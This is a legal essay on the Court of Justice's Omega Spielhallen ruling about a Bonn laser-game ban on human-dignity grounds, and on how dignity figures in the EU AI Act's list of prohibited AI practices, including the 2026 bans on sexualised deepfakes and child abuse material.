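# The Omega Spielhallen ruling and EU bans on AI practices that offend human dignity

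## The Bonn laser game and the ban on "playing at killing"

In Omega Spielhallen (Case C-36/02, 14 October 2004), the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, let the city of Bonn ban a laser game because the game offended human dignity. The ban limited one of the EU's basic market freedoms, the right to sell services from one member state into another, and the Court accepted dignity as a sufficient reason. Omega can therefore help to defend bans on uses of artificial intelligence, such as those in Article 5 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which keep certain AI practices off the EU market partly to protect dignity.

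### The game and the order

Omega Spielhallen- und Automatenaufstellungs-GmbH (Omega) ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn. The European Court of Justice's press release *Opinion of Advocate General Stix-Hackl in Case C-36/02* (2004) describes the premises as a large maze of partitions. (An Advocate General is the member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide.) Players carried laser devices styled like sub-machine guns and fired at sensors in the firing corridors and on other players' jackets. The first equipment was developed from a children's toy that anyone could buy.

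Some local residents opposed the project before it opened, and early in 1994 the Bonn police authority (the mayor's office, acting as guardian of public order) asked the company for a precise description of the game. According to the judgment, which Trüe reprints in *Introduction to EU Law*, the authority warned on 22 February that it would step in if people could "play at killing" there, and the company replied on 18 March that players only hit fixed sensors in the corridors. The laserdrome opened on 1 August. The authority then noticed the sensors on the jackets and issued its order on 14 September 1994.

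The order forbade the company to allow games "with the object of firing on human targets", whether by laser or another device such as infrared. The company would have to pay DEM 10,000, about €5,100, for each game in breach. The authority did not close the hall, and a game with only fixed sensors, which the company had described in March, remained lawful. The authority reasoned that the simulated homicide, and the trivialisation of violence that came with it, went against fundamental values prevailing in public opinion.

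The authority relied on Paragraph 14(1) of the North Rhine-Westphalia police law, which lets the authorities do whatever a particular case requires to avert a danger to "public order or safety". This general clause covers dangers that no specific statute addresses. Public safety includes the written law and interests such as life, health and property. Public order is vaguer. Freie Universität Berlin's *Laserdrome Loesungsvorschlag*, a model answer for law students about an imaginary laserdrome, gives the usual definition as the unwritten rules of conduct that, in the prevailing view of people in an area, are indispensable to orderly civic life.

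Some German scholars object that such a clause is too vague and lets the police decide what parliament should decide. The Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities, partly agreed. It held that once a new trade has become widespread, the legislature must regulate it and the authorities may no longer use a general clause to do so. But it considered laserdromes still a matter of individual cases, so the clause was enough.

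The case took years to reach that court. On 18 November 1994 the administrative court in Cologne provisionally allowed the game to continue. Freie Universität Berlin lists this decision among those that found such games at most tasteless, not unlawful. But the Cologne district authority rejected the company's objection to the order on 6 November 1995, the same Cologne court dismissed its action on 3 September 1998, and the state's higher administrative court dismissed its appeal on 27 September 2000. The company then appealed to the Federal Administrative Court on points of law.

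### Dignity in German law

That court considered the ban correct under German law, based on the opening words of the German constitution, the Basic Law: "Human dignity shall be inviolable." Hestermeyer's *Some Thoughts About Human Dignity* recounts that the drafters put dignity first because of the crimes of the Third Reich. German courts take "inviolable" literally. They may weigh a right such as freedom of speech against other interests and find a limit on it justified, but they accept no justification for violating dignity. The parties can therefore dispute only what counts as a violation.

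Germany's Federal Constitutional Court usually uses the "object formula" to decide whether the state has violated human dignity. Under this formula, the state may not reduce a human being to a mere object, or treat people in a way that puts in doubt their standing as subjects, beings who count for their own sake. The court applied the formula to a statute, enacted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. It struck down the provision because the state would have been killing the passengers and crew, who were themselves victims, as a means of saving others. Hestermeyer thinks the formula is a poor guide. Torture plainly violates dignity, but a police officer who tortures a suspected kidnapper to find the child may be treating the suspect precisely as someone responsible for a crime, so the word "object" does little to explain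 the violation. Hestermeyer believes the formula at best justifies a result that the court has reached by other means.

The laser game fits it badly too. Nobody in the maze was an object of the state, and it is hard to call the players objects of each other when all of them had come to shoot and be shot at. The Federal Administrative Court avoided this problem by recognising two ways of infringing dignity. One is to degrade an opponent, which the court did not find in Bonn. The other is to awaken or strengthen in the player an attitude that denies every person's claim to acknowledgement and respect, and the court found that acting out violence for fun did this. It therefore held that the game injured the dignity of the human being as a species, not that of any particular player. The Constitutional Court also includes the species in its definition of dignity, as in an order of December 2020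 that Hestermeyer translates.

Freie Universität Berlin reports that the court distinguished the laser game from computer games, which need not breed this attitude. A computer game simulates war on a fictional field, whereas in the laserdrome real people re-enacted combat in a life-size setting, with obstacles, cover and fog to heighten the effect. Players shot at real opponents, and the only difference from a real gunfight was that nobody got hurt. The court also distinguished the game from martial arts, because its aim was to "destroy" the opponent by technical means rather than to train and control the body. In the court's view, such realistic play with guns contradicted the weight that the Basic Law gives to life and bodily integrity. The court added that the game might make younger adults less able to tell fiction from reality and less inhibited about using weapons on other people.

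The weakest part of the argument is its prediction that the game will worsen people's attitudes. In a 2007 ruling on paintball, an administrative court in Dresden objected that the act itself must violate dignity. Otherwise the authorities could ban almost any harmless act on the suspicion that it might one day worsen somebody's attitude. The judges also saw no scientific findings that consuming violence makes people violent.

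The Federal Administrative Court held that it made no legal difference that the players took part freely and agreed to be shot at, because nobody may set aside the values of the constitution in a game for entertainment. This follows fairly naturally from the court's view of what was wrong with the game. If the wrong had been that the game degraded the opponent, the opponent's agreement might have mattered. But the court objected to an attitude towards human beings in general, and two players cannot waive a claim that belongs to everyone. The company's own fundamental rights did not change the outcome either.

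A model answer from Freie Universität Berlin compares this reasoning with the arguments German courts once used against peep shows, where dignity also served to forbid conduct in an assumed public interest rather than to protect anyone's freedom. It calls that use of dignity "not unproblematic", to say the least. The model answer favors finding a violation but concedes that the opposite view is about equally defensible.

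Many German judges took the opposite view. In April 2016 the administrative court in Weimar openly disagreed with the Federal Administrative Court and described laser games as a more high-tech version of dodgeball or cowboys and Indians. The court in Würzburg was much more critical that same month, but its concern was the effect on young people. Most courts now allow paintball. The broadcaster BRF reported that Bavaria's higher administrative court held in November 2012 that paintball does not violate human dignity, and so overturned the town of Lindau's refusal to permit a paintball hall. Freie Universität Berlin finds it odd to permit paintball and forbid laser games, since a paintball hit has physical effects and a laser hit has none. The highest administrative court thus supported the Bonn ban, but there was no consensus in Germany about what dignity requires of a game.

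### How EU law came in

Omega would have lost in 2001 on German law alone. But it had also argued that the ban infringed the freedom to provide services (then Article 49 of the EC Treaty, now Article 56 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, or TFEU). This freedom protects both sellers who offer services across borders within the EU and customers who receive them. A national rule can restrict this freedom even if it does not discriminate against foreigners. The Bonn order applied regardless of nationality, but it still shut out a service that the seller could lawfully provide in its home country.

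The seller was Pulsar International Ltd, a company from the United Kingdom, which was then an EU member state. Scheuer (2004), in *Human Dignity Is a Basic Right Protected by the Constitution*, notes that the game was not restricted there. The toy-based equipment had proved technically inadequate, and Omega switched to Pulsar's at some point after 2 December 1994. The two companies did not sign a franchise contract until 29 May 1997. Under it, the Bonn hall would run Pulsar's version of the game.

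The Bonn authority argued that its order could not have restricted trade between states, because in September 1994 Pulsar had delivered nothing and no contract obliged the Omega company to use the forbidden variant. The Court of Justice replied that the order forbade all future games of this kind, so it could restrict any dealings the two companies might develop later. The Court also readily accepts questions from national courts. It lets the national court judge whether it needs an answer, and refuses only questions that plainly have nothing to do with the dispute, are hypothetical, or come without the facts and law the Court needs. A local order against a single hall thus became a matter of EU law through a contract made more than two and a half years later.

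The ban also raised an issue of free movement of goods, since it was likely to deter Omega from buying Pulsar's equipment. The Court did not examine that issue, because any effect on imports of the special equipment was only a consequence of the restriction on the service.

A restriction does not breach the treaty if the member state can justify it. The treaty provides exceptions for public policy, public security and public health (Article 46 EC, which Article 55 extended to services). A state may use the public policy exception only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. German lawyers have to be careful not to confuse this exception with the "public order" of police law, because German uses *öffentliche Ordnung* for both. The police law concept depends partly on prevailing local opinion, whereas no member state can decide the scope of the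 European exception alone. Beyond the exceptions listed in the treaty, the Court accepts "overriding reasons relating to the public interest" for rules that apply without distinction to domestic and foreign business. Either way, the measure must be proportionate, meaning that it must suit its aim and go no further than necessary to achieve it.

The Federal Administrative Court was unsure whether a state could restrict a service only on the basis of a legal conception common to all member states. The doubt came from *Schindler* (1994), a lottery judgment in which the Court of Justice had referred to moral, religious and cultural considerations that led all member states to restrict gambling. If a common conception was required, the Bonn order was at risk, because the German court might find no shared European view of games that simulate killing. In two later gambling cases, *Läärä* and *Zenatti*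 (both 1999), the Court of Justice held that another state's choice of a different system of protection did not decide whether a measure was necessary and proportionate, which suggested that no common conception was required. On that reading, the German judges thought that the order could stand, and that dignity was so important in both Community and German law that they would not have to examine proportionality further.

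They did not settle the point themselves. On 24 October 2001 they stayed the case and asked for a preliminary ruling, the procedure by which a national court sends a question of EU law to the Court of Justice and then, with the answer in hand, decides the dispute itself. (The Federal Administrative Court did so on 13 December 2006, against the company.)

The question, as Trüe reprints it, was whether the treaty's rules on services and goods allow national law to prohibit a commercial activity, here a laserdrome with simulated killing, "because it offends against the values enshrined in the constitution". According to the European Court of Justice's press release *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-36/02* (2004), the essential point was whether such a restriction had to rest on a conception of law common to all the member states. The German reference, as Freie Universität Berlin quotes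 it, was blunter on this point. The question there was whether those treaty rules permit a state's law to require a ban on a commercial game for violating that state's own constitutional values when the other member states hold no corresponding convictions.

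## How the Court of Justice tested the ban

On 14 October 2004 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not prevent the Bonn order. In the text Trüe reprints, five judges dealt with the substance in only 19 paragraphs (23 to 41). They separated the question of a common legal conception from the more basic question of whether a state may ever ban an economic activity to protect a constitutional value (paragraph 23).

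### The reasoning step by step

The Court first found that the order restricted the freedom to provide services and, incidentally, the free movement of goods (paragraph 25). But when one freedom is "entirely secondary" to another, the Court normally examines only the main one (paragraph 26), which here was the freedom to provide services (paragraph 27).

The Court then turned to the treaty's public policy exception. It noted that the Bonn authority had invoked a danger to public policy and that the police law used the same term (28). The Court moved rather quickly here, without explaining why a danger to public order in German police law was also a danger to public policy in the EU sense. The choice of exception matters for other cases. Because the treaty itself provides for the public policy exception, the Court did not have to check whether the order treated domestic and foreign firms alike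 (29), though nobody disputed that it did.

Because public policy is an exception to a basic freedom, the Court reads it strictly and requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat (30). Yet the circumstances that justify the exception may vary "from one country to another and from one era to another", so national authorities have some discretion (31). Both principles go back to *Van Duyn* (1974), where the Court let the United Kingdom refuse entry to a Dutch woman who had taken a job with the Church of Scientology.

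To decide whether there was a threat in Bonn, the judges relied on what the German authorities and courts had found about the game and human dignity (32). The Court protects fundamental rights as general principles of EU law, which it derives from the member states' shared constitutional traditions and from human rights treaties, above all the European Convention on Human Rights (33). Respect for human dignity is one of these principles, so protecting it was undoubtedly a legitimate aim in EU law. The Court considered it "immaterial" that Germany also treats dignity as an independent fundamental right (34). It did not mention Article 1 of the Charter, which was not yet binding.

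The Court then held that protecting fundamental rights can justify limiting a market freedom (35). It took this sentence almost word for word from *Schmidberger* (2003), a case about the free movement of goods. In June 1998 the Austrian authorities had let environmental protesters block the Brenner motorway, which links Italy with Germany, for almost 30 hours. Schmidberger, a German haulage company, sued Austria because its lorries could not get through (Schorkopf, *Nationale Grundrechte in der Dogmatik der Grundfreiheiten*, 2004). The Court accepted Austria's justification that it had allowed the protest to respect the protesters' freedom of expression and assembly. In *Omega*, the Court applied the same principle to services, and to a ban that the state itself had imposed.

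Besides having a good reason, the measure must be necessary (36). The Court dealt here with the German judges' doubt about *Schindler*, a case in which British customs had seized invitations to join a German lottery. It explained that it had not meant its remark about all member states, in paragraph 60 of that judgment, as a general test for national restrictions. The states need not share one conception of "the precise way" in which to protect a right or interest (37). The Court also confirmed what it had held in *Läärä* and *Zenatti* about other states' different choices (38). In paragraph 37, the Court let states disagree about how to protect dignity, but it did not say that they may disagree about whether dignity deserves protection.

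The Court observed that the Bonn order matched the level of protection of human dignity that the German constitution seeks to guarantee. The order also covered only the variant of the game in which players fired at people, so it did not go further than necessary (39). The restriction was therefore justified (40). The Court ruled that EU law "does not preclude" such a ban (41), which allowed Germany to prohibit the game without requiring other states to do the same.

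### The Advocate General's route

Advocate General Stix-Hackl had proposed the same result on 18 March 2004, and the Court cited her Opinion on dignity. She explained more fully than the Court why a state cannot rely on its own constitution alone. According to the Court's summary of her Opinion, EU law would no longer apply uniformly if states could do so. A state needs a ground that EU law recognises, such as public policy, and that concept must be interpreted in light of the EU's own requirement to protect dignity. She added that not every breach of national rules is a breach of public policy in the EU sense.

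The Advocate General started from the view that fundamental rights and market freedoms rank equally in EU law. *Interaction of Fundamental (Human) Rights and Fundamental (Market) Freedoms in the EU* (Perišin, 2006) quotes her reasoning on this point. If all member states recognise a right, it is also an EU right, and the Court can ask how to reconcile it with the market freedom, as in *Schmidberger* (paragraph 72 of the Opinion). Dignity did not fit this model well. Outside Germany it mostly appeared as "a general article of faith" or a constitutional principle, rather than a rule courts could enforce on its own (paragraph 84). The Court could not assume that the German and EU guarantees had the same content (paragraphs 92 and 93). She therefore treated the ban as an exception to a market freedom, and Germany had to justify that exception.

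The Court followed this route in *Omega* without saying how it would treat other rights. Perišin considers that a real gap, and the scholars she cites disagreed even about *Schmidberger*. Barnard thought that the Court had treated fundamental rights as a public interest requirement outside the treaty's list of exceptions, Brown saw a "floating" justification that belonged to no category, and Gonzales thought that the Court had ranked rights above market freedoms. The category can decide a case because, on the Court's traditional approach, only the exceptions written into the treaty can justify a measure that discriminates against foreign goods or services. Perišin would let fundamental rights justify even such a measure if protecting the right requires it.

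She also sees an older conflict behind the judgment. In 1974 the German Constitutional Court said that German fundamental rights would prevail over Community law as long as the Community had not resolved the conflict between them. In 1986 it promised to stop reviewing Community law against those rights as long as the Community's own protection remained substantially similar. The Court of Justice therefore had an interest in protecting dignity about as well as the German constitution did. It did so by placing dignity within public policy and leaving Germany some discretion, without making the German concept binding on the other member states.

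### Objections to the judgment

The Court took a single sentence to decide that the ban was necessary. Bulterman and Kranenborg (2006), in *What if Rules on Free Movement and Human Rights Collide?*, thought that the Court had approached the conflict in the right way but should have reviewed the German measure more thoroughly. The contrast with *Schmidberger* supports this criticism. There, Schorkopf reports, the judges noted that the protest was a single event, limited in place and time, and that the protesters did not aim to restrict trade. They also noted the authorities' steps to reduce disruption, such as signposting other routes and running more trains. In *Omega*, the Court did not ask whether an age limit or less realistic equipment would have been enough.

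In the Court's defence, the order was already narrow, since the company could still offer the game with fixed sensors. An age limit would not remove the affront to dignity if it lies in shooting at people for fun. Stix-Hackl also thought a milder measure was probably not possible. The Court examined proportionality even though the German judges had thought further examination unnecessary. This defence is convincing on the affront itself, but less so on the worry about young players, which an age limit might well have addressed.

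The Court also asked for no evidence of harm. It required a genuine and sufficiently serious threat, but accepted the German view of the game as proof of one, without citing any study of players or any incident. The lack of evidence is defensible only if playing the game is itself the affront, as the Dresden court required in the paintball case, because no study can show whether a game offends a value. But the German courts had partly relied on a prediction about the players' attitudes. The Court's formal answer describes the activity as "an affront to human dignity", but the judges never said which of the two views they accepted.

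The ban protected human dignity, although everyone in the maze had chosen to play and nobody there had asked for that protection. Dignity can support either side of a dispute about consenting adults, because courts have given the word different meanings. *Human Dignity in Legal Argumentation* (Horák, 2022) reports that some courts use it to support personal autonomy, while others derive from it a duty to live and act in a dignified manner. Horák's examples of the duty are the German peep-show ruling of 1981 and a French ruling of 1995, which upheld a ban on "dwarf-throwing" shows although the man whom customers threw had agreed to it.

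Horák concludes that dignity, where it serves as the source of all human rights, should guide the interpretation of other rules and should not decide cases directly. In that role, dignity has no specific content of its own, and both parties could claim it. The Omega ruling only partly fits this view. The Court used dignity to interpret public policy, but dignity was also the whole reason for the ban.

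The best defence of the Court's approach to consent is that it did not decide whether players can waive their dignity. That was a question of German law, which the German courts had answered. The Court asked only whether their answer was compatible with EU law, and players in Britain remained free to play the game. Still, the judges gave no weight to what the customers wanted, though a court that weighs interests would normally mention those on the other side.

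The objection with the widest consequences is that Omega may let each state define its own exceptions. The German constitution supplied both the value and the level of protection, and the German courts confirmed that the game violated it, so it is hard to see what the strict reading of public policy added. Ackermann observed in a 2005 case note on Omega that nobody had yet fully explored how this defence would affect restrictive state measures. Perišin expected many new cases. For example, a state that requires its own language on product labels might invoke the linguistic diversity protected by Article 22 of the Charter, as well as the usual grounds of health and consumer protection.

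A value that a state uses to justify a ban must also have a place in EU law, the Court can review whether the threat is serious, and the measure must be proportionate. Stix-Hackl's Opinion makes the first condition especially clear. But that condition excludes very little when the value is dignity, since every member state accepts dignity in some form and each can define it differently. In 2004 the Court had not yet shown how it would treat a state that interpreted a shared value in a way the rest of the EU could not accept.

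### The limits the Court set later

In *Sayn-Wittgenstein* (Case C-208/09, 22 December 2010), the Court extended its reasoning to another constitutional value, equality. An Austrian woman living in Germany had acquired the surname "Fürstin von Sayn-Wittgenstein" ("Fürstin" means princess) when a German adopted her as an adult. Austria had abolished its nobility in 1919, and its authorities later removed the noble elements from her name in the civil register. The Court held that this restricted her freedom to move and live within the EU, but that Austria could justify it on grounds of public policy, to keep all citizens equal before the law. It repeated that member states need not share one conception of how to protect such a value, and took account of Austria's national identity, which the EU must respect. But the case does not show that a purely national value would be enough, because equality,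 like dignity, is a general principle of EU law.

Hungary's restrictions singled out a group of people and went much further than Germany's ban on a game or Austria's removal of a title. In June 2021 Hungary passed a law with "stricter measures" against people convicted of paedophilia. The law also restricted what minors could see or hear about homosexuality, gender reassignment and gender identities that differ from a person's sex at birth. It limited the hours for television programmes on these subjects, barred advertising and other content about them from reaching anyone under 18, and restricted sex education. The European Commission sued Hungary directly, and on 21 April 2026 the Court ruled against Hungary on every point in *Commission v Hungary* (Case C-769/22). The Court sat as the Full Court, which it does only in exceptional cases.

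The Court began its analysis of services much as it had in Omega. The law restricted the freedom to provide and receive services, but children's interests and parents' rights could in principle justify such restrictions, according to *Values of the European Union* (2026), the Court's press release on the judgment. Where the EU has no harmonising rules, states also have some discretion to decide which content is harmful to minors.

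The restrictions failed because Hungary had used that margin to discriminate. The law covered programmes about gay and transgender people but not comparable programmes about other people. It rested on the assumption that any portrayal of gay or transgender people harms children, whatever its content. The Court held that the restrictions undermined the essence of the Charter's ban on discrimination based on sex or sexual orientation. A restriction that does this cannot be justified, so no balancing was needed. The Court added that Hungary could protect minors from unsuitable programmes without discriminating.

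Unlike in Omega, the judges did not simply accept the state's claim of harm. According to the Court of Justice's case-law digest for April 2026, they held that content is not potentially harmful merely because it portrays or promotes homosexuality. They rejected the state's claim because it was discriminatory, whereas the Bonn order applied to all players alike, so the ruling does not mean that every state must now produce scientific evidence for a moral ban.

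The Court also found a breach of Article 1 of the Charter, the right to human dignity, for the first time, as the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) notes. The Court's digest sets out what the breach consisted of:

- The law stigmatised and marginalised a minority solely because of their gender identity or sexual orientation.
- Its title, together with its content, associated these people with convicted paedophiles.
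- It treated a group that forms an integral part of society as a threat that needed special legal treatment, and so established, maintained or reinforced their social "invisibility".

This breach comes closer to the classic idea of degrading somebody than anything that happened in Bonn, because it had identifiable victims who had not agreed to their treatment, and the state itself had caused the harm. In Omega the state had used dignity to justify restricting a service, but here dignity was a reason why the state could not do so. The Court explained that dignity is part of the substance of all Charter rights, so nobody may use one of those rights to harm another person's dignity. Hungary therefore could not rely on the rights of children or parents to justify what it had done.

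The outcome on services did not depend on the finding on dignity, since the restrictions had already failed as discrimination. Río Santos (2026), in *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable*, remarks that the formal ruling looks at first like an ordinary internal market condemnation. The ruling was unusual because the Court separately found that Hungary had breached Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), which lists the EU's founding values, starting with human dignity.

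Hungary argued that the EU could enforce these values only through Article 7 TEU, a political procedure in which the other governments decide. The Court disagreed and held that Article 2 binds the member states and is more than a statement of policy. It relied on the article's wording and history, and on the rule that a country must respect these values before it can join the EU. But the Commission can win a case under Article 2 only if the breach is "manifest and particularly serious". Breaches of several Charter rights may be a sign of that.

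Hungary also relied on its national identity, as Austria had done. The Court replied that the treaty protects national identity only to the extent that it is consistent with the values in Article 2. States have some latitude in how they implement these values, but the obligations are the same for every state. This can be reconciled with Omega, even though the states in that case did not have to share one conception of dignity. Omega concerned different ways of protecting a person's dignity, and Germany had chosen a stricter one than the United Kingdom. Hungary's law violated the dignity of the people it targeted, and no state's conception of dignity can justify that.

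The Court still allows the kind of latitude it gave Germany in 2004. On 16 April 2026, five days before the Hungarian judgment, it ruled in *European Lotto and Betting* (Case C-440/23) on a general German ban on online casino games, which had kept out companies with a Maltese licence. According to the Court of Justice's digest, the Court accepted the ban even though Germany treated sports betting differently and later replaced the ban with a licensing system. The Court held that even states with the same aims may seek different levels of protection and use different means to achieve them.

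## What human dignity does in the AI Act's list of prohibited practices

The Bonn authority acted under a general clause that covered any danger to public order, and the courts then had to decide whether the game offended human dignity. In Article 5 of the AI Act, by contrast, the EU's legislature listed particular practices in advance and set conditions for each. The word "dignity" appears only in the reasons given for the prohibitions, not in their text, and some prohibitions rest on it much more than others.

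### How Article 5 works

Article 5 bans placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it for any of the listed practices. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, whether paid or free. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, or starting to use a system built in-house. Use covers everything after that, including misuse. The first two acts concern the provider, who develops the system or has it developed. Use concerns the deployer, which is the company, authority or professional that runs the system.

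The Act does not apply to AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, or to research before a system reaches the market. Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers. The Act largely exempts providers of free and open-source systems, but they must still comply with Article 5.

The eight original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), dated two days later, explain how the Commission interprets each one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

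A breach carries the Act's highest fines, up to EUR 35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Each member state decides whether and how far to fine its own public authorities, a significant exception because the list includes police cameras and scoring by the state. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them.

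In recital 28, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, the legislature gave its general reasons for banning practices it called "particularly harmful and abusive". It said they conflict with "respect for human dignity" and other EU values, such as equality and democracy, and endanger Charter rights, including non-discrimination, data protection and private life. Dignity comes first, but these reasons apply equally to every ban, so the reasons for the individual bans are more informative.

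| Point of Article 5(1) | Prohibited practice | Main limits | Dignity among the specific reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation | Distorting people's decisions through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Only with actual or reasonably likely significant harm | Yes |
| (b) Exploitation | Distorting behaviour by exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Same harm condition | Yes |
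| (ba) Sexualised deepfakes (new) | Generating or altering realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person | Lawful with that person's explicit consent | Yes |
| (bb) Child sexual abuse material (new) | Generating or altering such material | Exception for lawful work such as criminal investigation | Yes |
| (c) Social scoring | Scoring people over time on behaviour or personal characteristics | Only if bad treatment follows in an unrelated context, or is unjustified or disproportionate | Yes |
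| (d) Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | No |
| (e) Face scraping | Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate collection from the internet or CCTV | Targeted searches remain lawful | No |
| (f) Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Exception for medical and safety reasons | Yes |
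| (g) Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets | Yes |
| (h) Live biometric identification | Use in public spaces for law enforcement | Three exceptions, such as searching for abducted people | No |

### Bans that rest largely on dignity

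The Commission relies on dignity most fully when explaining the bans on manipulation and exploitation. It writes that both bans protect the right to dignity in Article 1 of the Charter, which includes individual autonomy, against AI systems that reduce people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". This is very close to the German Constitutional Court's object formula. The formula fits these bans better than it fit the laserdrome in Omega, because the players there had chosen their game, while a system that flashes messages too briefly to notice bypasses people's judgement.

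The ban applies, however, only if the technique materially distorts a decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A system that treats its users as tools without causing or being likely to cause such harm remains lawful under this ban, whereas in the Bonn case the affront to dignity was enough to justify a prohibition.

The ban on manipulation also covers a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. In that case, nobody set out to use another person as a tool, so the objection must be to what happens to the victim.

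For social scoring, the European Commission again puts dignity first, followed by non-discrimination, equality, data protection and private life. It fears that scores will exclude people from society and be used for social control. The ban still allows some scoring. A lender may assess creditworthiness from relevant financial data, and an online shop may offer quicker refunds to customers who rarely return goods. But a tax authority may not select taxpayers for investigation because of their dual nationality or number of children.

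The line between permitted and forbidden scoring is not always clear. An authority may use data on behaviour in refugee camps to decide about resettlement, provided it follows migration law. If it monitors individual refugees over time to estimate who might abscond, the ban may apply. In both cases officials judge people by their behaviour in a camp. Whether the ban applies depends on whether the data are relevant to the decision and the consequences are proportionate, which are tests of fairness. Dignity explains why exclusion from society is grave, but it does little to help an official tell a permitted score from a forbidden one.

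The Commission's plainest statement about dignity concerns biometric categorisation. It writes that systems assigning people to groups by race or by political or sexual orientation "violate human dignity" and also endanger privacy and non-discrimination. The sorting itself is the wrong, and the ban applies even if there is no significant harm or the person consents. Such sorting somewhat resembles the stigma that Hungary's law had placed on a minority.

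Most of the limits on this ban are compatible with that reason. Developers may label faces by ethnicity to check that a dataset represents everyone, because this does not single out anybody for treatment. The ban also covers systems that infer religion from a face but not those that infer it from a headscarf or a cross, because clothes and accessories are not biometric data. This limit is harder to explain, since a person sorted by religion would hardly notice which method the system used.

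### Bans that rest mainly on other reasons

Dignity plays a smaller part in the ban on emotion recognition. In recital 44 the legislature mainly doubted the science. The systems have limited reliability because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary over time. The legislature also feared discrimination and intrusion into people's rights. The Commission mentions privacy, dignity and freedom of thought among these rights. These concerns are greater at work and in education, where employees and students are in a weak position.

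A system that worked would remove much of the case for the ban if the main objection is that the systems are unreliable. It would make the problem worse if the main objection is intrusion, because managers would learn more about their employees' feelings. Dignity is therefore likely to become more important to this ban as the technology improves. Even so, the medical and safety exception lets an employer measure the stress of somebody who works with dangerous machines, though not the boredom of somebody at a desk, which shows that the legislature did not regard every reading of an employee's emotions as a violation.

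The Commission does not mention dignity in its specific reasons for the ban on crime prediction. It cites recital 42, under which people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not on what an AI system predicts from their profile. It also connects the ban with the presumption of innocence. A dignity argument would have been easy to make, because predicting crime from a profile treats a person as a set of statistics and not as somebody who can still decide what to do. But the ban is too narrow to express that idea fully, since police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

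The ban on scraping faces protects privacy, personal data and anonymity. The legislature referred in recital 43 to a "feeling of mass surveillance". It restricted live biometric identification for similar reasons. Police cameras that recognise passers-by affect the private lives of much of the population and may discourage people from attending demonstrations, and technical errors may lead to discrimination.

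This last ban covers only the use of such systems, so a company may still sell them. A member state may also allow its police to use them to search for missing people and certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. In recital 33 the legislature accepted that a substantial public interest can outweigh the risks to fundamental rights. German courts allow no such weighing once they have found a violation of dignity. If the legislature had based this ban on dignity in the German sense, the exceptions would have been much harder to defend.

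### The prohibitions added in 2026

The Act requires the Commission to keep Article 5 under review, and the first additions came after a scandal in early 2026. Users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, added two prohibitions. They have applied since 2 December 2026 and, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), carry the same maximum fines as the others.

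The original list did not deal with fake nude images directly. The Commission had mentioned sexually explicit deepfakes among the crimes that the bans on manipulation and exploitation might help to prevent. But those bans apply only if the system distorts somebody's behaviour, and a system that makes a fake nude image usually has not influenced the behaviour of the person shown.

Dignity was prominent in the case for the new bans. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, described such material as an attack on fundamental rights, "particularly the inviolability of human dignity and the right to privacy". According to EWTN News' *Brussels bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps days before Pope Leo’s AI encyclical*, he and his colleagues insisted on placing the bans in Article 5. In recital 11, the EU legislature described non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and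 abuse, particularly against women, and said that the systems endanger victims' dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life. In recital 14, it listed the Charter rights that the bans protect, beginning with Article 1, on human dignity.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, gives the exact wording of point (ba). The point covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It does not cover cartoonish depictions or mere enhancement of an existing image, such as a change of background.

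Whether an image is lawful therefore depends on consent, although the players' consent did not matter in Bonn. The two positions are compatible because the German judges objected to an attitude towards human beings in general, while a sexualised deepfake wrongs the person it depicts, who can decide whether to allow it.

Point (bb), on child sexual abuse material, is closer to the Bonn reasoning. It applies regardless of consent, and the legislature's concern extends to wholly synthetic material, which need not show any real child. The legislature wrote that such material risks "normalising, amplifying and perpetuating sexual violence against children". The German Federal Administrative Court had likewise objected to the attitude that simulated killing might strengthen in the players. The legislature cited no study in the recital for its prediction either, but the danger it feared was much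 more serious than anything in the laserdrome, and it concerned children.

Dignity does not tell a developer what to do about a general image generator that somebody might misuse. The legislature answered that question with a technical test. A provider breaks the new rules in two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

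Safeguards may include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A deployer breaks the rules only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so an accidental image is not a breach.

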